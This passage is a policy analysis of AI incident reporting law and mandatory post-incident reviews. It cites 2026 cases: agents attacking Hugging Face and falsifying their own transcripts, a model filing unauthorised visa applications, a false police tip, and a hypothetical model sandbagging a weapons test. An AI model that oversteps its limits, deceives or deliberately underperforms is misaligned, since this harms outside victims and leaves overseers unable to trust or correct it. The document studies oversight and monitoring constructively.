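A parliamentary hearing followed on 6 October, 26 days after the government learned of the access. Unlike METR, a parliament can ask questions without the company's permission. It can usually summon witnesses, though it may struggle to compel people or documents from a company based in San Francisco. A hearing also doesn't give members six days with the transcripts, so even if they know which questions to ask, they may be unable to check the answers.

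### Where the reviews depended on goodwill

Here is how the four reviews compare:

| | WilmerHale | OpenAI on Hugging Face | METR and Redwood | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who ordered it | OpenAI's new board | OpenAI | OpenAI, by agreement with METR | Anthropic |
| Who ran it | A law firm | Staff, outside lawyers and security experts | Three outside researchers | Staff, working with Irregular |
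| What they could see | Over 30,000 documents and dozens of witnesses | The company's own systems and records | About 1,300 transcripts, the main message board and nine researchers | 141,006 test runs |
| What came out | A summary | A technical report and a post | A long report that OpenAI could redact | A detailed post |
| How long it took | About three months | 37 days from the link to Hugging Face | 28 days from the agreement | 7 days, with more analysis to follow |
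| What changed | Board membership, a hotline and conflict rules | Monitoring, isolation and rules for stopping tests | Nothing directly, since it had no power to order changes | Containment, monitoring and rules for testing firms |

The 2026 reviews were fast, and detailed enough that other developers could look for the same problems. Anthropic started its search two days after OpenAI's disclosure. A legal process might have taken many months to produce as much detail.

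However, OpenAI and Anthropic kept control of the questions, and the published findings cover the agents much better than the people in charge of them. Readers can learn almost hour by hour how agents divided up their work on the message board, but not why the on-call staff let the June run continue. This is partly because only the agents leave transcripts, but OpenAI also chose to let outsiders study the agents and to keep the review of its own decisions in-house.

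The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to record incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's investigation. METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. Only a few have led to a detailed public review, and outsiders can't tell how many of the others the companies investigated privately or what they found.

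## What must an AI company do by law after a serious incident?

In most places, an AI company only has to notify an authority, and only if the incident fits a fairly narrow definition. The EU's code of practice is the main exception, because companies that sign it promise to analyse the causes of a serious incident and report what they find. California's law doesn't require that, and New York's apparently won't either when it takes effect in January 2027. No US federal law requires AI companies in general to report incidents.

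### California

SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident, three of which require actual harm. Kodama and Chen list these three as death or injury from loss of control of a model, death or injury after someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get round the developer's controls. It doesn't require harm, but the deception must show a materially increased catastrophic risk and must occur outside a test designed to provoke it.

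The company must report the incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If it discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The report can be very short. According to the text of SB 53 on Counsel Stack, a legal research site, it must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved the company's internal use of a model. A company could write all of this without knowing why the incident happened. That is reasonable for a first notice, but SB 53 does not require a second one. A company that later discovers the cause "may" amend its report, but the law does not require it to.

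The Office of Emergency Services must review each report, but the reporting section gives it no power to demand documents or interview staff. The office can pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but the public can't get them through a records request. From 2027 the office must send the legislature and governor a yearly report with anonymised, aggregated information. If only two incidents occurred in a year, the yearly report could hardly explain either without revealing the company involved.

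In *Trust but Verify*, a guide to implementing SB 53, Ziosi (2026) writes that California will need to ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

The 15 days also start only when the company discovers the incident, so a company that never finds an incident because it didn't search its records has no deadline for reporting it. Anthropic's models broke into real systems from April 2026, but Anthropic discovered this only when it searched its records in July. If those break-ins had qualified, a report would have been due around 8 August, more than three months after the first one.

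A large developer can bind itself to do more, because its published safety framework is enforceable. If the framework promises a root-cause analysis after every critical incident, the developer breaks the law by skipping one.

SB 53's fines for failing to report apply only to large developers, although smaller frontier developers have the same duty.

### New York

From 1 January 2027, the RAISE Act will require companies to report a serious incident within 72 hours, instead of the 15 days allowed by California's SB 53. Kodama and Chen describe the laws as otherwise quite similar, though RAISE requires more detailed safety frameworks. They don't mention a duty to analyse causes. A company covered by both laws will have to prepare its report within three days, so California will probably get faster reports too.

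A short deadline helps an authority warn other possible victims, but it makes the report less likely to explain the causes usefully. On 20 July, OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack, so a 72-hour report would have been due on 23 July. By then OpenAI knew which agents were responsible but could hardly have known why they had done it. Its own technical report took 37 days, and even then METR's researchers emphasised a different motive.

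### The European Union

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the European AI Office. The code of practice gives companies 2 days to file a first report after a serious disruption to critical infrastructure, 5 days after a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 days after a death, and 15 days after serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

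Companies then have to keep investigating. They must send an update at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. Their reports must include a root-cause analysis, the chain of events, any related patterns they noticed while monitoring the model, and the corrective measures they have taken or recommend.

This is close to a mandatory post-incident review, but the company conducts it itself and doesn't have to publish it. The code also focuses the root-cause analysis mainly on the model's outputs and the safeguards that failed. After an attack like the one on Hugging Face, a company could perhaps satisfy the code by explaining how the agents reached the internet, without explaining why its on-call staff had let an earlier test continue. The AI Office can ask for more information, but only if it notices that something is missing.

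The root-cause requirement also has a weak legal basis because it comes from the code, which is voluntary. The AI Act itself requires "relevant information" about an incident and doesn't mention root causes. Meta, which hasn't signed the code, has to show that it complies with the Act in some other adequate way, and could argue that a shorter account is enough.

The Act's coverage of security breaches is also open to dispute. Its definition of a serious incident lists death and serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, and serious harm to property or the environment. If thieves copied a model's weights but hadn't yet used them, a company could argue that the theft isn't a serious incident until somebody suffers harm, and that the code's five-day deadline goes further than the Act. The AI Office could reply that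 the definition includes indirect harm, and that the Act separately requires companies to protect their models from theft. The company's reading fits the wording better, but it could leave the authorities unaware of the theft until someone used the stolen model. The code's signatories have less room to make this argument because they have accepted the five-day deadline.

The three sets of rules compare as follows:

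| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU, AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Death, injury or catastrophic harm, or a model that deceives its developer | Similar to California's | Serious harm to people, rights, property, the environment or infrastructure; under the code, also serious security breaches |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, then updates and a final report |
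| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority in the 24-hour cases | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | European AI Office |
| Cause analysis | None | Apparently none | Root-cause analysis by the company, under the code |
| Publication | Anonymised yearly report | Yearly report by the new office | None required |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation, large developers only | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

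A company with $20 billion in annual revenue could face a European fine of up to $600 million, which is 600 times California's maximum for one violation.

SB 53 doesn't require a company to tell the organisation its model attacked. When OpenAI's agents got into Australia's Medicare system, a report to California would have helped the Australian government only if someone in California had passed it on. SB 53's list of bodies that may receive reports doesn't include foreign governments.

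### No general federal duty

A Reuters explainer carried by CNA in September 2026 reported that American law had no broad requirement for AI developers to disclose dangerous model behaviour that hadn't yet caused concrete harm. Some general laws cover particular consequences. A listed company must disclose the nature, scope, timing and likely impact of a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors. All 50 states require companies to notify people after certain leaks of personal data. Neither rule is aimed at finding out why a model misbehaved.

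The White House appeared to change this in October. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that after Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had sent unauthorised visa applications to the State Department, President Trump's new Super Intelligence Force said developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and quickly remedy any harm. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) quotes the warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated".

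This statement probably didn't create a legal duty. The task force isn't a regulator. The voluntary accord that AI companies signed in September doesn't require them to notify a regulator and sets no deadlines, according to *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco* in the Slovenian newspaper Delo. Task force members discussed no new laws or rules at their first meeting, according to the White House account in NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*.

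Two days later, the group's chair, Jay Clayton, cited the visa applications as a reason to consider mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). Companies therefore probably had no legal duty to report at the time.

A company that ignored the statement might still face action under other laws. The Federal Trade Commission, for example, can act against a company that advertises its safety while hiding known weaknesses. But the commission would have to prove the deception, and the failure to report wouldn't be an offence in itself.

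By mid-November the task force was still working on national reporting standards, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, citing Bloomberg, says the group advised agencies to limit companies' liability for cybersecurity incidents for 12 months, so that AI companies would report more of them. Geller's *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks* describes the relief as meant for companies whose defences AI had overwhelmed, and as more helpful to Hugging Face, the victim of the July attack, than to OpenAI. The task force's recommendations are due around February 2027.

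### Two bills on reporting

Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act in June 2026. The bill would require developers of models designated by the Department of Commerce to report problems to the department within seven days of discovering them. Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence* lists triggers including theft of a model's weights, attempts to evade human oversight or resist shutdown, and evidence that a model can speed up the development of more powerful AI. For the most serious incidents, the department would have to notify congressional leaders within 48 hours.

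Moran's bill also covers dangerous capabilities that haven't yet led to an incident. In Bullock and Arnold's hypothetical, a company's own tests show that its new model can carry out cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Under SB 53, that result isn't a critical safety incident, because nobody has been harmed and the model hasn't deceived anyone. Under Moran's bill, the company would probably have to report it within a week, before an engineer there had to decide whether to risk her job by reporting it herself.

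The bill provides for supplementary reports as companies learn more, but Moran's announcement doesn't mention a duty to analyse causes. Delo reports that the bill has stalled, and it too will lapse in January unless Congress passes it.

The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would set a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents to the Commerce Department. Three of its four triggers require no harm: unauthorised access to model weights, a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls, and loss of control of a model. The bill is considerably broader than SB 53, and the government would learn of incidents sooner. But the July text requires a report to include only the date, the reason the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use, and leaves further details to later regulations. It gives the department no power to demand documents about an incident or compel a company to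 explain it.

According to Lau and colleagues, Trahan's rewritten version of the bill would expand incident reporting, but she had released only an outline by the end of November. It still has to be introduced, but it probably has a better chance of passing than the July text because Democrats will control both chambers in January.

### Attempts to override the states

The July version of the FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas, including incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The federal rule would require faster and broader reporting than California's, but neither California nor any other state could then add a requirement for root-cause analysis, which SB 53 lacks.

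Trahan's rewrite, outlined on 19 November, would leave stricter state laws in force. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises the question of who would decide which laws are more protective. A state law could require a more thorough report than the federal law but allow more time for it. For example, the state might require a full analysis of the causes within 15 days, while the federal law required a report within 72 hours but no analysis. Congress could avoid the problem by letting states add requirements to the federal report.

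Anthropic has circulated a draft bill that would require companies to report major safety incidents to the Commerce Department and would override some state laws on incident reporting, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The podcast host Rob Wiblin objects that the bill would stop states from requiring incident reports and undo most of the main AI safety laws in California, New York and Illinois. Anthropic has said it will rewrite the section on state laws, but the changes Wiblin describes concern evaluators and emergency shutdown, so the ban on state reporting rules might well survive.

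None of these proposals is law. The Trump administration has tried to weaken state AI laws through an executive order, a legislative framework and a proposed Federal Trade Commission statement, but none of the three is a statute. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. Companies therefore still have to follow SB 53, and more states may pass similar laws. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that the Utah legislator Doug Fiefia plans to reintroduce a bill that would require AI companies to report incidents.

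SB 53 already contains a gentler way to combine state and federal rules. The Office of Emergency Services can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least roughly as strict as California's. A company can then choose to follow the federal standard instead, but it violates California law if it fails to meet that standard. So if the White House task force produces a voluntary reporting standard that is strict enough, California could make it enforceable against any company that chose it.

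### A test that harmed nobody

The visa applications show how much these rules leave out. Anthropic had asked a model to complete a practice copy of a government form. The copy failed to load, so the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete applications there between May and August 2026. The department processed none of them and said the model had not compromised its systems. Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government.

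SB 53 probably didn't require that report. Nobody was hurt, and Hoefer's account doesn't suggest that the model deceived Anthropic. The RAISE Act probably wouldn't require one for a similar incident next year. Twenty unprocessed applications are unlikely to count as serious harm or a serious security breach under the EU's rules. If the model was unreleased, the AI Act might not apply at all, because its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research and development before they reach the market. The four-day rule for listed companies didn't apply either, since Anthropic didn't file to go public until October.

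California might still learn about the underlying problem from the summaries that large developers must send to its Office of Emergency Services, by default every three months. These cover any assessment of catastrophic risk from a developer's internal use of its models. But Anthropic would have to mention the visa forms only if it considered them relevant to such a risk, and the summaries are confidential.

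Suppose the model had also deleted the record of its submissions so that Anthropic's monitors wouldn't notice. SB 53's exception for tests designed to provoke deception wouldn't apply, because a form-filling exercise isn't designed to do that. Anthropic would then have to decide whether the deletion showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. It could reasonably say no, because the task was harmless, or yes, because a model that hides a visa form might hide something worse. If Anthropic said no, the state wouldn't receive a report and would have little chance to disagree.

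The proposed federal rules might have covered the original episode. The agent took significant actions outside its instructions, which seems to fit the definition of a control incident in the voluntary federal guidance from October, as described in National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. Coverage under the FRONTIER Act would depend on whether a model that ends up on a live government website counts as a loss of control, which the July text doesn't make clear. Under Moran's bill, Anthropic would probably have to report the episode only if the model had been trying to evade oversight.

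A broader definition would catch more warnings like this one, but also many trivial mistakes. Anthropic found only six break-ins when it reviewed 141,006 test runs, few enough for any agency to handle. If it had to report every run in which a model did something it wasn't told to do, even a rate of 1 percent would produce about 1,400 reports. A legislature could require immediate notice when a model affects an outside system, as happened here, and let companies summarise the rest every few months.

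## What would a full mandatory review contain, and who would run it?

A full mandatory review would start automatically after certain kinds of incident and end only when someone had checked, months later, that the fixes worked. For the most serious incidents, an independent board that can demand evidence would probably be best placed to run it. Members of Congress proposed two investigation boards in 2026, but neither would reliably investigate an incident confined to one company.

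The closest thing to an official template is voluntary guidance that three American agencies issued on 16 October 2026. They are the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards, the National Security Agency (NSA), and CISA, which helps defend civilian government networks. The guidance lists ten practices for companies that train or test AI agents. Its title uses "super intelligence" because a recent executive order tells federal agencies to use that term instead of "AI", according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

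### Which incidents count

The three agencies built on NIST's general advice on cyber incidents, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025). But Anthropic and Microsoft had told NIST that the existing definitions didn't fit an authorised agent that causes harm, according to the Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026).

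The October guidance therefore defines a new category, the control incident. An agent causes one if it takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's stated or implied limits. The AI system is the source of the incident, rather than the target as a computer system is in an ordinary cyber incident, and the incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. The agencies exclude cases where an attacker tricks the agent with hidden instructions, because somebody did instruct the agent.

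As Hoefer argues, the 20 visa applications that Anthropic's model sent to the State Department fit this definition fairly well, because giving the model a practice form implied that it should not use the real one. Anthropic could still dispute whether submitting an incomplete form is a "significant" action, though that is harder to argue when the model submitted 20.

The guidance defines a near miss as an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident. The episode would have been a near miss if a network filter had stopped the model before it reached the State Department's site. The department's decision not to process the forms doesn't make the episode a near miss, because the model had already gone beyond its task by then.

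Even the basic facts of this case need checking. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026) dates 19 of the applications to August 2025, while HuffPost Greece's *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ* dates all 20 to 2026. PJ Media also notes that Anthropic's report didn't name the agency whose practice form had failed to load, so outsiders have had to infer that the incident in the report was the visa case.

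### The trigger

Another Anthropic case is better documented and can illustrate every step of a review. At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The model falsely claimed to "recall seeing someone matching the description" near the scene. The site's spam filter caught the tip, so no homicide investigator received it. Anthropic discovered the submission on 28 September and told the police on 7 October.

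It's hard to say whether this was a control incident. The model was inventing and performing example tasks on randomly selected web pages. According to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, Anthropic had told it not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit "anything destructive", but hadn't ruled out submitting forms. Anthropic could argue that the model obeyed its instructions. A critic could answer that the model broke an implied limit, because no sensible operator lets a model lie to murder investigators.

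The critic has the better argument, but a company that decides for itself whether it needs a review will be tempted to accept the opposing argument. A law could avoid the dispute by adding a simpler trigger for reviews, such as any test in which a model sends false information to a real outside organisation.

### Preserving the evidence

Once a review is triggered, the company has to stop deleting potential evidence. The agencies recommend keeping the model's weights, intermediate versions saved during training, the test environment, network logs and even records of actions that the controls blocked, as far as investigators need them. National Law Review adds that the logs should be timestamped, tamper-resistant and complete enough to reconstruct the agent's actions and written reasoning.

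This duty has to begin before anyone knows about an incident, because detection can be slow. Anthropic took 72 days to find the Philadelphia tip. If it had deleted test records after 60 days, the evidence would have been gone 12 days before Anthropic found the tip. Anthropic quoted the tip in its report, so it evidently kept at least part of the record. A review would have to find out whether it also kept the model's reasoning and the exact version of the test software.

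Some of the best evidence is outside the company. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive at the security firm Mitiga recommends treating an agent's account of itself as an unverified claim and relying on logs that the receiving system creates. In Philadelphia, those would be the website's logs and the spam filter's record. Mitiga sells security to potential victims, but the advice is sound, especially since OpenAI's agents falsified some of their own transcripts during the Hugging Face attack.

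### Reconstructing events

Investigators would next build a timeline of what the model and people did. For the model, they would need to know when the test software selected the police page, what task the model set itself, and whether it recognised that the page was real. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police* reports that the model left the name and contact fields blank, and investigators would also need to know why.

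The human side of the timeline has two gaps, one of 72 days and one of nine. Anthropic has partly explained the first. It began searching its transcripts in July, starting with cybersecurity tests and incidents as serious as the break-ins it had already found, and extended the search to milder cases only later. A review would have to establish when Anthropic first scanned the Philadelphia transcript and whether an earlier scan missed it. Anthropic doesn't appear to have explained the second gap, when it waited nine days to tell the police.

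Investigators can't read everything themselves. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes a search that would take one person about 915 years, reading day and night at one minute per transcript. Reviewers therefore have to let AI systems do most of the reading. The agencies recommend that people verify the key facts and that models from a different family check the results. The outside researchers at OpenAI had to rely heavily on one of the models involved in the attack.

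Rerunning the model is useful but may not settle what happened. Participants in a NIST workshop pointed out that an AI system can behave differently under similar conditions, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. If Haiku would submit a false tip in one of every 100 attempts, ten reruns would produce no false tips about 90 percent of the time. Investigators would need about 300 reruns without a false tip to be 95 percent confident that the true rate was below 1 percent.

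### Finding the causes

Anthropic's explanation is that Claude seemed to have been producing example content for its task, not trying to mislead anyone to achieve a goal. This is plausible for a model that had been told to invent tasks, and the blank contact fields are consistent with it. A review would test the explanation by giving the model the same page with different instructions. If it stops submitting forms when told not to, the gap in the instructions was probably an important cause. If it still sometimes submits them, better instructions won't be enough.

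The visa forms are a reason to take the second possibility seriously, because in that case the model went beyond the practice form it had been given.

At the managerial level, a review would investigate who approved a test on random live websites, who wrote the list of forbidden actions, and whether anyone pointed out that the list omitted forms. It would also investigate who was responsible for reading the transcripts and why they didn't do so in July. The public doesn't know any of this. The answers matter because a company that only corrects the list will probably leave something else off the next one.

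Commercial causes are easy to overlook because no single engineer is responsible for them. Live websites are free and varied, while realistic copies take time and money to build, so cost may have influenced the design of the test. Anthropic also filed to go public in October, and a thorough reviewer would check whether this affected when it told the police, though there is no public evidence that it did.

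These levels can lead to different diagnoses of the same events. The Next Web concluded that the cases it covered showed a weakness in how companies arrange outside evaluations, not separate failures by four models. It also reported that Anthropic had identified two faults in the models' reasoning, recklessness and a tendency to interpret evidence in ways that justified what they were doing. Both diagnoses could be correct, in which case fixing only the evaluation arrangements would leave the models' faults in place.

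### Corrective actions

Each finding should state a cause, the evidence for it and how confident the investigators are. Each corrective action should address a particular finding. The agencies recommend writing an after-action report and strengthening controls, but a mandatory review would need to be stricter about who does what by when.

According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip to Philadelphia police*, Anthropic told the police that it had ended the automated test and added a validation step for future ones. It hasn't said publicly who is responsible for that step. A fuller list might look like this, with invented owners and dates:

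| Corrective action | Owner | Due | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block form submissions to live websites during automated tests | Head of evaluations | Before similar tests resume | Replay the July run and see whether the block works |
| Search older test records for other submissions | Head of security | 30 days | Have people reread a random sample |
| Tell affected organisations within 72 hours of discovery | General counsel | 14 days | Compare discovery and notification dates in later cases |

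Under the third action, the police would have received notice by 1 October, six days earlier than they did. Faster detection would have helped much more, since 72 of the 81 days passed before Anthropic knew about the tip.

### Permission to restart

The agencies recommend that a company check its monitors, logs, shutdown mechanisms and network limits before it restarts an agent. The company should also show that the new controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying the agent's recorded actions. The replay tests the controls, while rerunning the model measures how often it repeats the behaviour. A control built after an incident can be expected to pass a replay of it, so reviewers should also try variations, such as a form on a hospital's website.

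Incidents during training need extra care because training a model on records of the incident could reinforce the behaviour or teach the model to hide it better. The agencies recommend designing the recovery to avoid both.

Under the guidance, work resumes when senior leaders are satisfied with the risk, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. Anthropic's condition for itself is somewhat firmer. The company has cut off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its safeguards and monitoring reliably detect this kind of behaviour, HuffPost Greece reports. But Anthropic decides what "reliably" means and whether it has met the condition. A mandatory review would set the standard in advance and have someone outside the project confirm the result. The standard might, for example, require monitors to catch 99 of 100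 planted violations within an hour.

The pause should cover only work that shares the suspected cause. Japan AISI, the Japanese government's AI safety institute, warns that organisations may suspend whole systems unnecessarily if they can't tell how far an incident reaches. Stopping all of Anthropic's tests because one of them submitted a form would also stop its tests for dangerous capabilities.

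### Publication and the later check

Anthropic published its account on 9 October, two days after it contacted the police. It didn't name the affected organisations, and said some had asked it not to. That is a fair reason. The police named themselves, but nobody had to confirm that Anthropic had described the other cases accurately. The agencies recommend sharing details with the public as early as feasible, where appropriate. A law could require the company to publish the timeline, causes and corrective actions, but let it withhold personal data, model secrets and unfixed security flaws.

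Someone then has to check, perhaps six months later, whether the company took the actions and whether they worked. The agencies suggest placing decoys called "canaries" in test environments to raise an alarm when an agent goes somewhere it shouldn't. A reviewer could similarly plant a fake police form among the web pages the model visits. If the model fills in the form and Anthropic notices within an hour, detection has improved greatly since July, but if nobody notices for a week, the corrective action has had little practical effect.

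### Who could run it

The company can start a review fastest and knows its own systems best. Anthropic found the Philadelphia tip itself, and no outsider would have known which transcripts to ask for. But a company running its own review would be investigating its own managers.

An outside firm hired by the company brings a fresh perspective and some independence. The agencies recommend independent auditors for checking controls, and National Law Review advises an outside forensic audit after an incident. The weakness is that the company pays the reviewers and can limit their questions and access, as OpenAI did in the Hugging Face investigation, even if nobody asks for a favourable conclusion. A law could improve this a good deal by setting the minimum scope and letting an authority choose the firm.

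A regulator could compel the company to answer and punish it for refusing. But employees may say less to an agency that can fine their employer, and a regulator may be reluctant to find that its own supervision contributed to the crisis. The United States also has no obvious regulator for the job. The White House's task force demanded full openness from Anthropic but named no penalty for refusing, according to TVN24's *AI znów poza kontrolą. Model składał wnioski wizowe i fałszywe zgłoszenie zabójstwa*.

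An independent board has no rules of its own to defend and no fines to impose, so it can examine both the company and the regulator. It would need a permanent staff who understand frontier models, and it couldn't investigate every incident. The Mitiga executive counts roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised actions by AI agents that four companies disclosed between July and October 2026, and thinks the true number is over 80. Even at the disclosed rate of about 90 a year, a board that completed ten reviews a year would cover only about one in nine.

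Companies should review ordinary incidents to a legal standard, and a board should review the most serious ones. The board should also be able to inspect a sample of the companies' own reviews, so that a company can't avoid scrutiny by classifying everything as minor. The Philadelphia tip would be a good case to inspect because nobody was hurt, but the detection failure could easily leave something worse unnoticed.

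### Two proposed boards

Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed the Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations Act on 24 September 2026. According to ExecutiveGov, it would create an independent five-member board that could subpoena evidence but not regulate, and would have to publish its findings. The board would examine technical, organisational and systemic causes, which are close to the three levels a full review needs. *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the board would also investigate oversight failures at companies like OpenAI.

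Representatives Morgan Luttrell, a Texas Republican, and Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, introduced the ROOT CAUSE Act on 18 November. It would create a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board inside CISA. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the board would have no power to regulate and that its reviews would not assign civil or criminal liability.

| | Markey's bill | ROOT CAUSE Act |
|---|---|---|
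| Location | Independent federal body | Within CISA |
| Access to evidence | Subpoena power | Rules on access to information; reports mention no subpoena power |
| Power to regulate | None | None |
| Starting a review | Not specified in reports | Majority vote, using published criteria |
| Main subject | Major cyber incidents, near misses and failures of oversight | Major cyber incidents, including attacks linked to AI |
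| Findings | Public reports required | Causes and recommendations; publication not specified in reports |

Subpoena power is the most important difference. Without it, a board might have to negotiate access much as METR did, and a company with something to hide could refuse. The board's location also matters, because CISA helped write the October guidance and a board there could find it awkward to conclude that the guidance had failed. CISA is also short of staff. *Dems seek top-to-bottom assessment of CISA workforce* (Starks, 2026) reports that around 1,000 workers have left. *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats* (ExecutiveGov) describes a companion bill that would help CISA recruit AI specialists from companies, universities and national laboratories, but only through a pilot programme.

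### Would either board reach an incident inside one company?

Both boards could probably investigate an attack like the one on Hugging Face, in which one company's agents broke into another's servers. The Philadelphia tip would almost certainly fall outside both bills, because the police found no unauthorised access to their systems, so it was hardly a cyber incident, let alone a major one. The visa forms did involve a federal system, which Markey's bill covers, but the model used a public form and didn't break in.

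It is less clear whether Markey's board could investigate an incident confined to one company. A week before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's agents took over a shared software service inside the company, and tests resumed within days. The board would investigate incidents on non-federal systems, "particularly" those that support critical infrastructure, which seems to allow for others. It could also examine breakdowns in incident response, which fits this episode well. But to investigate an internal outage, the board would have to regard it as major or as part of a wider problem.

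The ROOT CAUSE board would examine significant incidents affecting American organisations, so the outage at OpenAI could qualify. But a majority would have to vote for a review, and the board might well decline, because the outage had harmed nobody outside OpenAI and the board's agency is concerned mainly with national security and infrastructure. After the attack on Hugging Face, either board could have studied the outage as one of the attack's causes, but that would have been too late to prevent the attack.

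Some of the most worrying internal incidents wouldn't involve a breach. Suppose a model deliberately does badly on a test of its ability to design weapons, and the company releases it because of the result. No system has been attacked, so neither board would have a cyber incident to investigate. Congress could fix this by adding the October guidance's definition of a control incident to either bill. The model's conduct would then probably qualify, because it undermined a test its operator relied on for oversight.

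The board would still need to learn of an incident before it could review it. Markey's bill would create a voluntary, anonymised system for individuals and organisations to report near misses, but it would cover only cybersecurity events that could have disrupted critical communications or commerce, or exposed sensitive information. It would not cover a faked test result, so an engineer who knew of one would have to report it elsewhere.

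Both bills will lapse in January unless Congress passes them first. The new Democratic majorities should help Markey if he reintroduces his. House Democrats have also signalled that they plan to investigate AI companies (Johnson, 2026, *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*). A congressional committee can subpoena a company over a purely internal incident without a new law, though its members would choose cases for political reasons as well as for their lessons.

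## Do mandatory reviews prevent the next failure?

Mandatory reviews often lead to fixes for the specific fault behind an accident, and some of those fixes have almost certainly prevented other accidents. But no field has measured how many failures its reviews prevent. Aviation has the best record, and hospitals have a weak one. Recent reviews of a failed bank and of a hack at Microsoft diagnosed the problems clearly, but it is much less certain that they reduced the chance of a repeat.

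### Aviation

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates every civil aviation accident in the United States, along with significant accidents on railways, roads, waterways and pipelines. Congress took it out of the Department of Transportation in 1974 so that it could judge the department's agencies objectively. The board determines the probable cause of each accident and recommends changes, but it can't order anyone to make them. The department must answer recommendations in writing within 90 days.

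Recipients have carried out 82 percent of the more than 13,000 recommendations that the NTSB has closed, according to its *Annual Report to Congress 2025*. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation Acceptance Rates by Year* (2009) lists rates between 80.5 and 82.5 percent for every year from 1988 to 2008. These rates are so steady that they are probably running totals, which would hide a bad year.

Success rates also vary widely between recipients. In 2025 the board closed 113 recommendations as acceptably handled and 12 as unacceptably handled, an overall success rate of 90 percent. (The NTSB's *Safety Recommendations* page gives lower counts, 67 and 9, but nearly the same rate.) The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) handled 9 acceptably and 6 unacceptably, a rate of 60 percent. For recipients outside the federal transport agencies and the Coast Guard, such as companies and states, the rate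 was 94 percent.

The FAA may get the harder recommendations, since a rule for every airline costs more than a change to one manufacturer's manual. But the 82 percent figure leaves out open recommendations, and at the end of 2025 the FAA had 60 of these with responses that the board considered unacceptable.

The collision near Washington on 29 January 2025 shows the board's strengths and its limits. An Army helicopter hit an airliner that was about to land, killing all 67 people on the two aircraft. The helicopter route left at most 75 feet between helicopters and planes approaching one of the runways. The board issued two urgent recommendations on 7 March, 37 days after the crash, and the transportation secretary acted on them immediately. In January 2026 the FAA made some of the changes permanent, so helicopters and planes no longer share the airspace around the airport, according to AP's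 *Investigators say deadly midair collision near DC followed years of ignored warnings* (2026).

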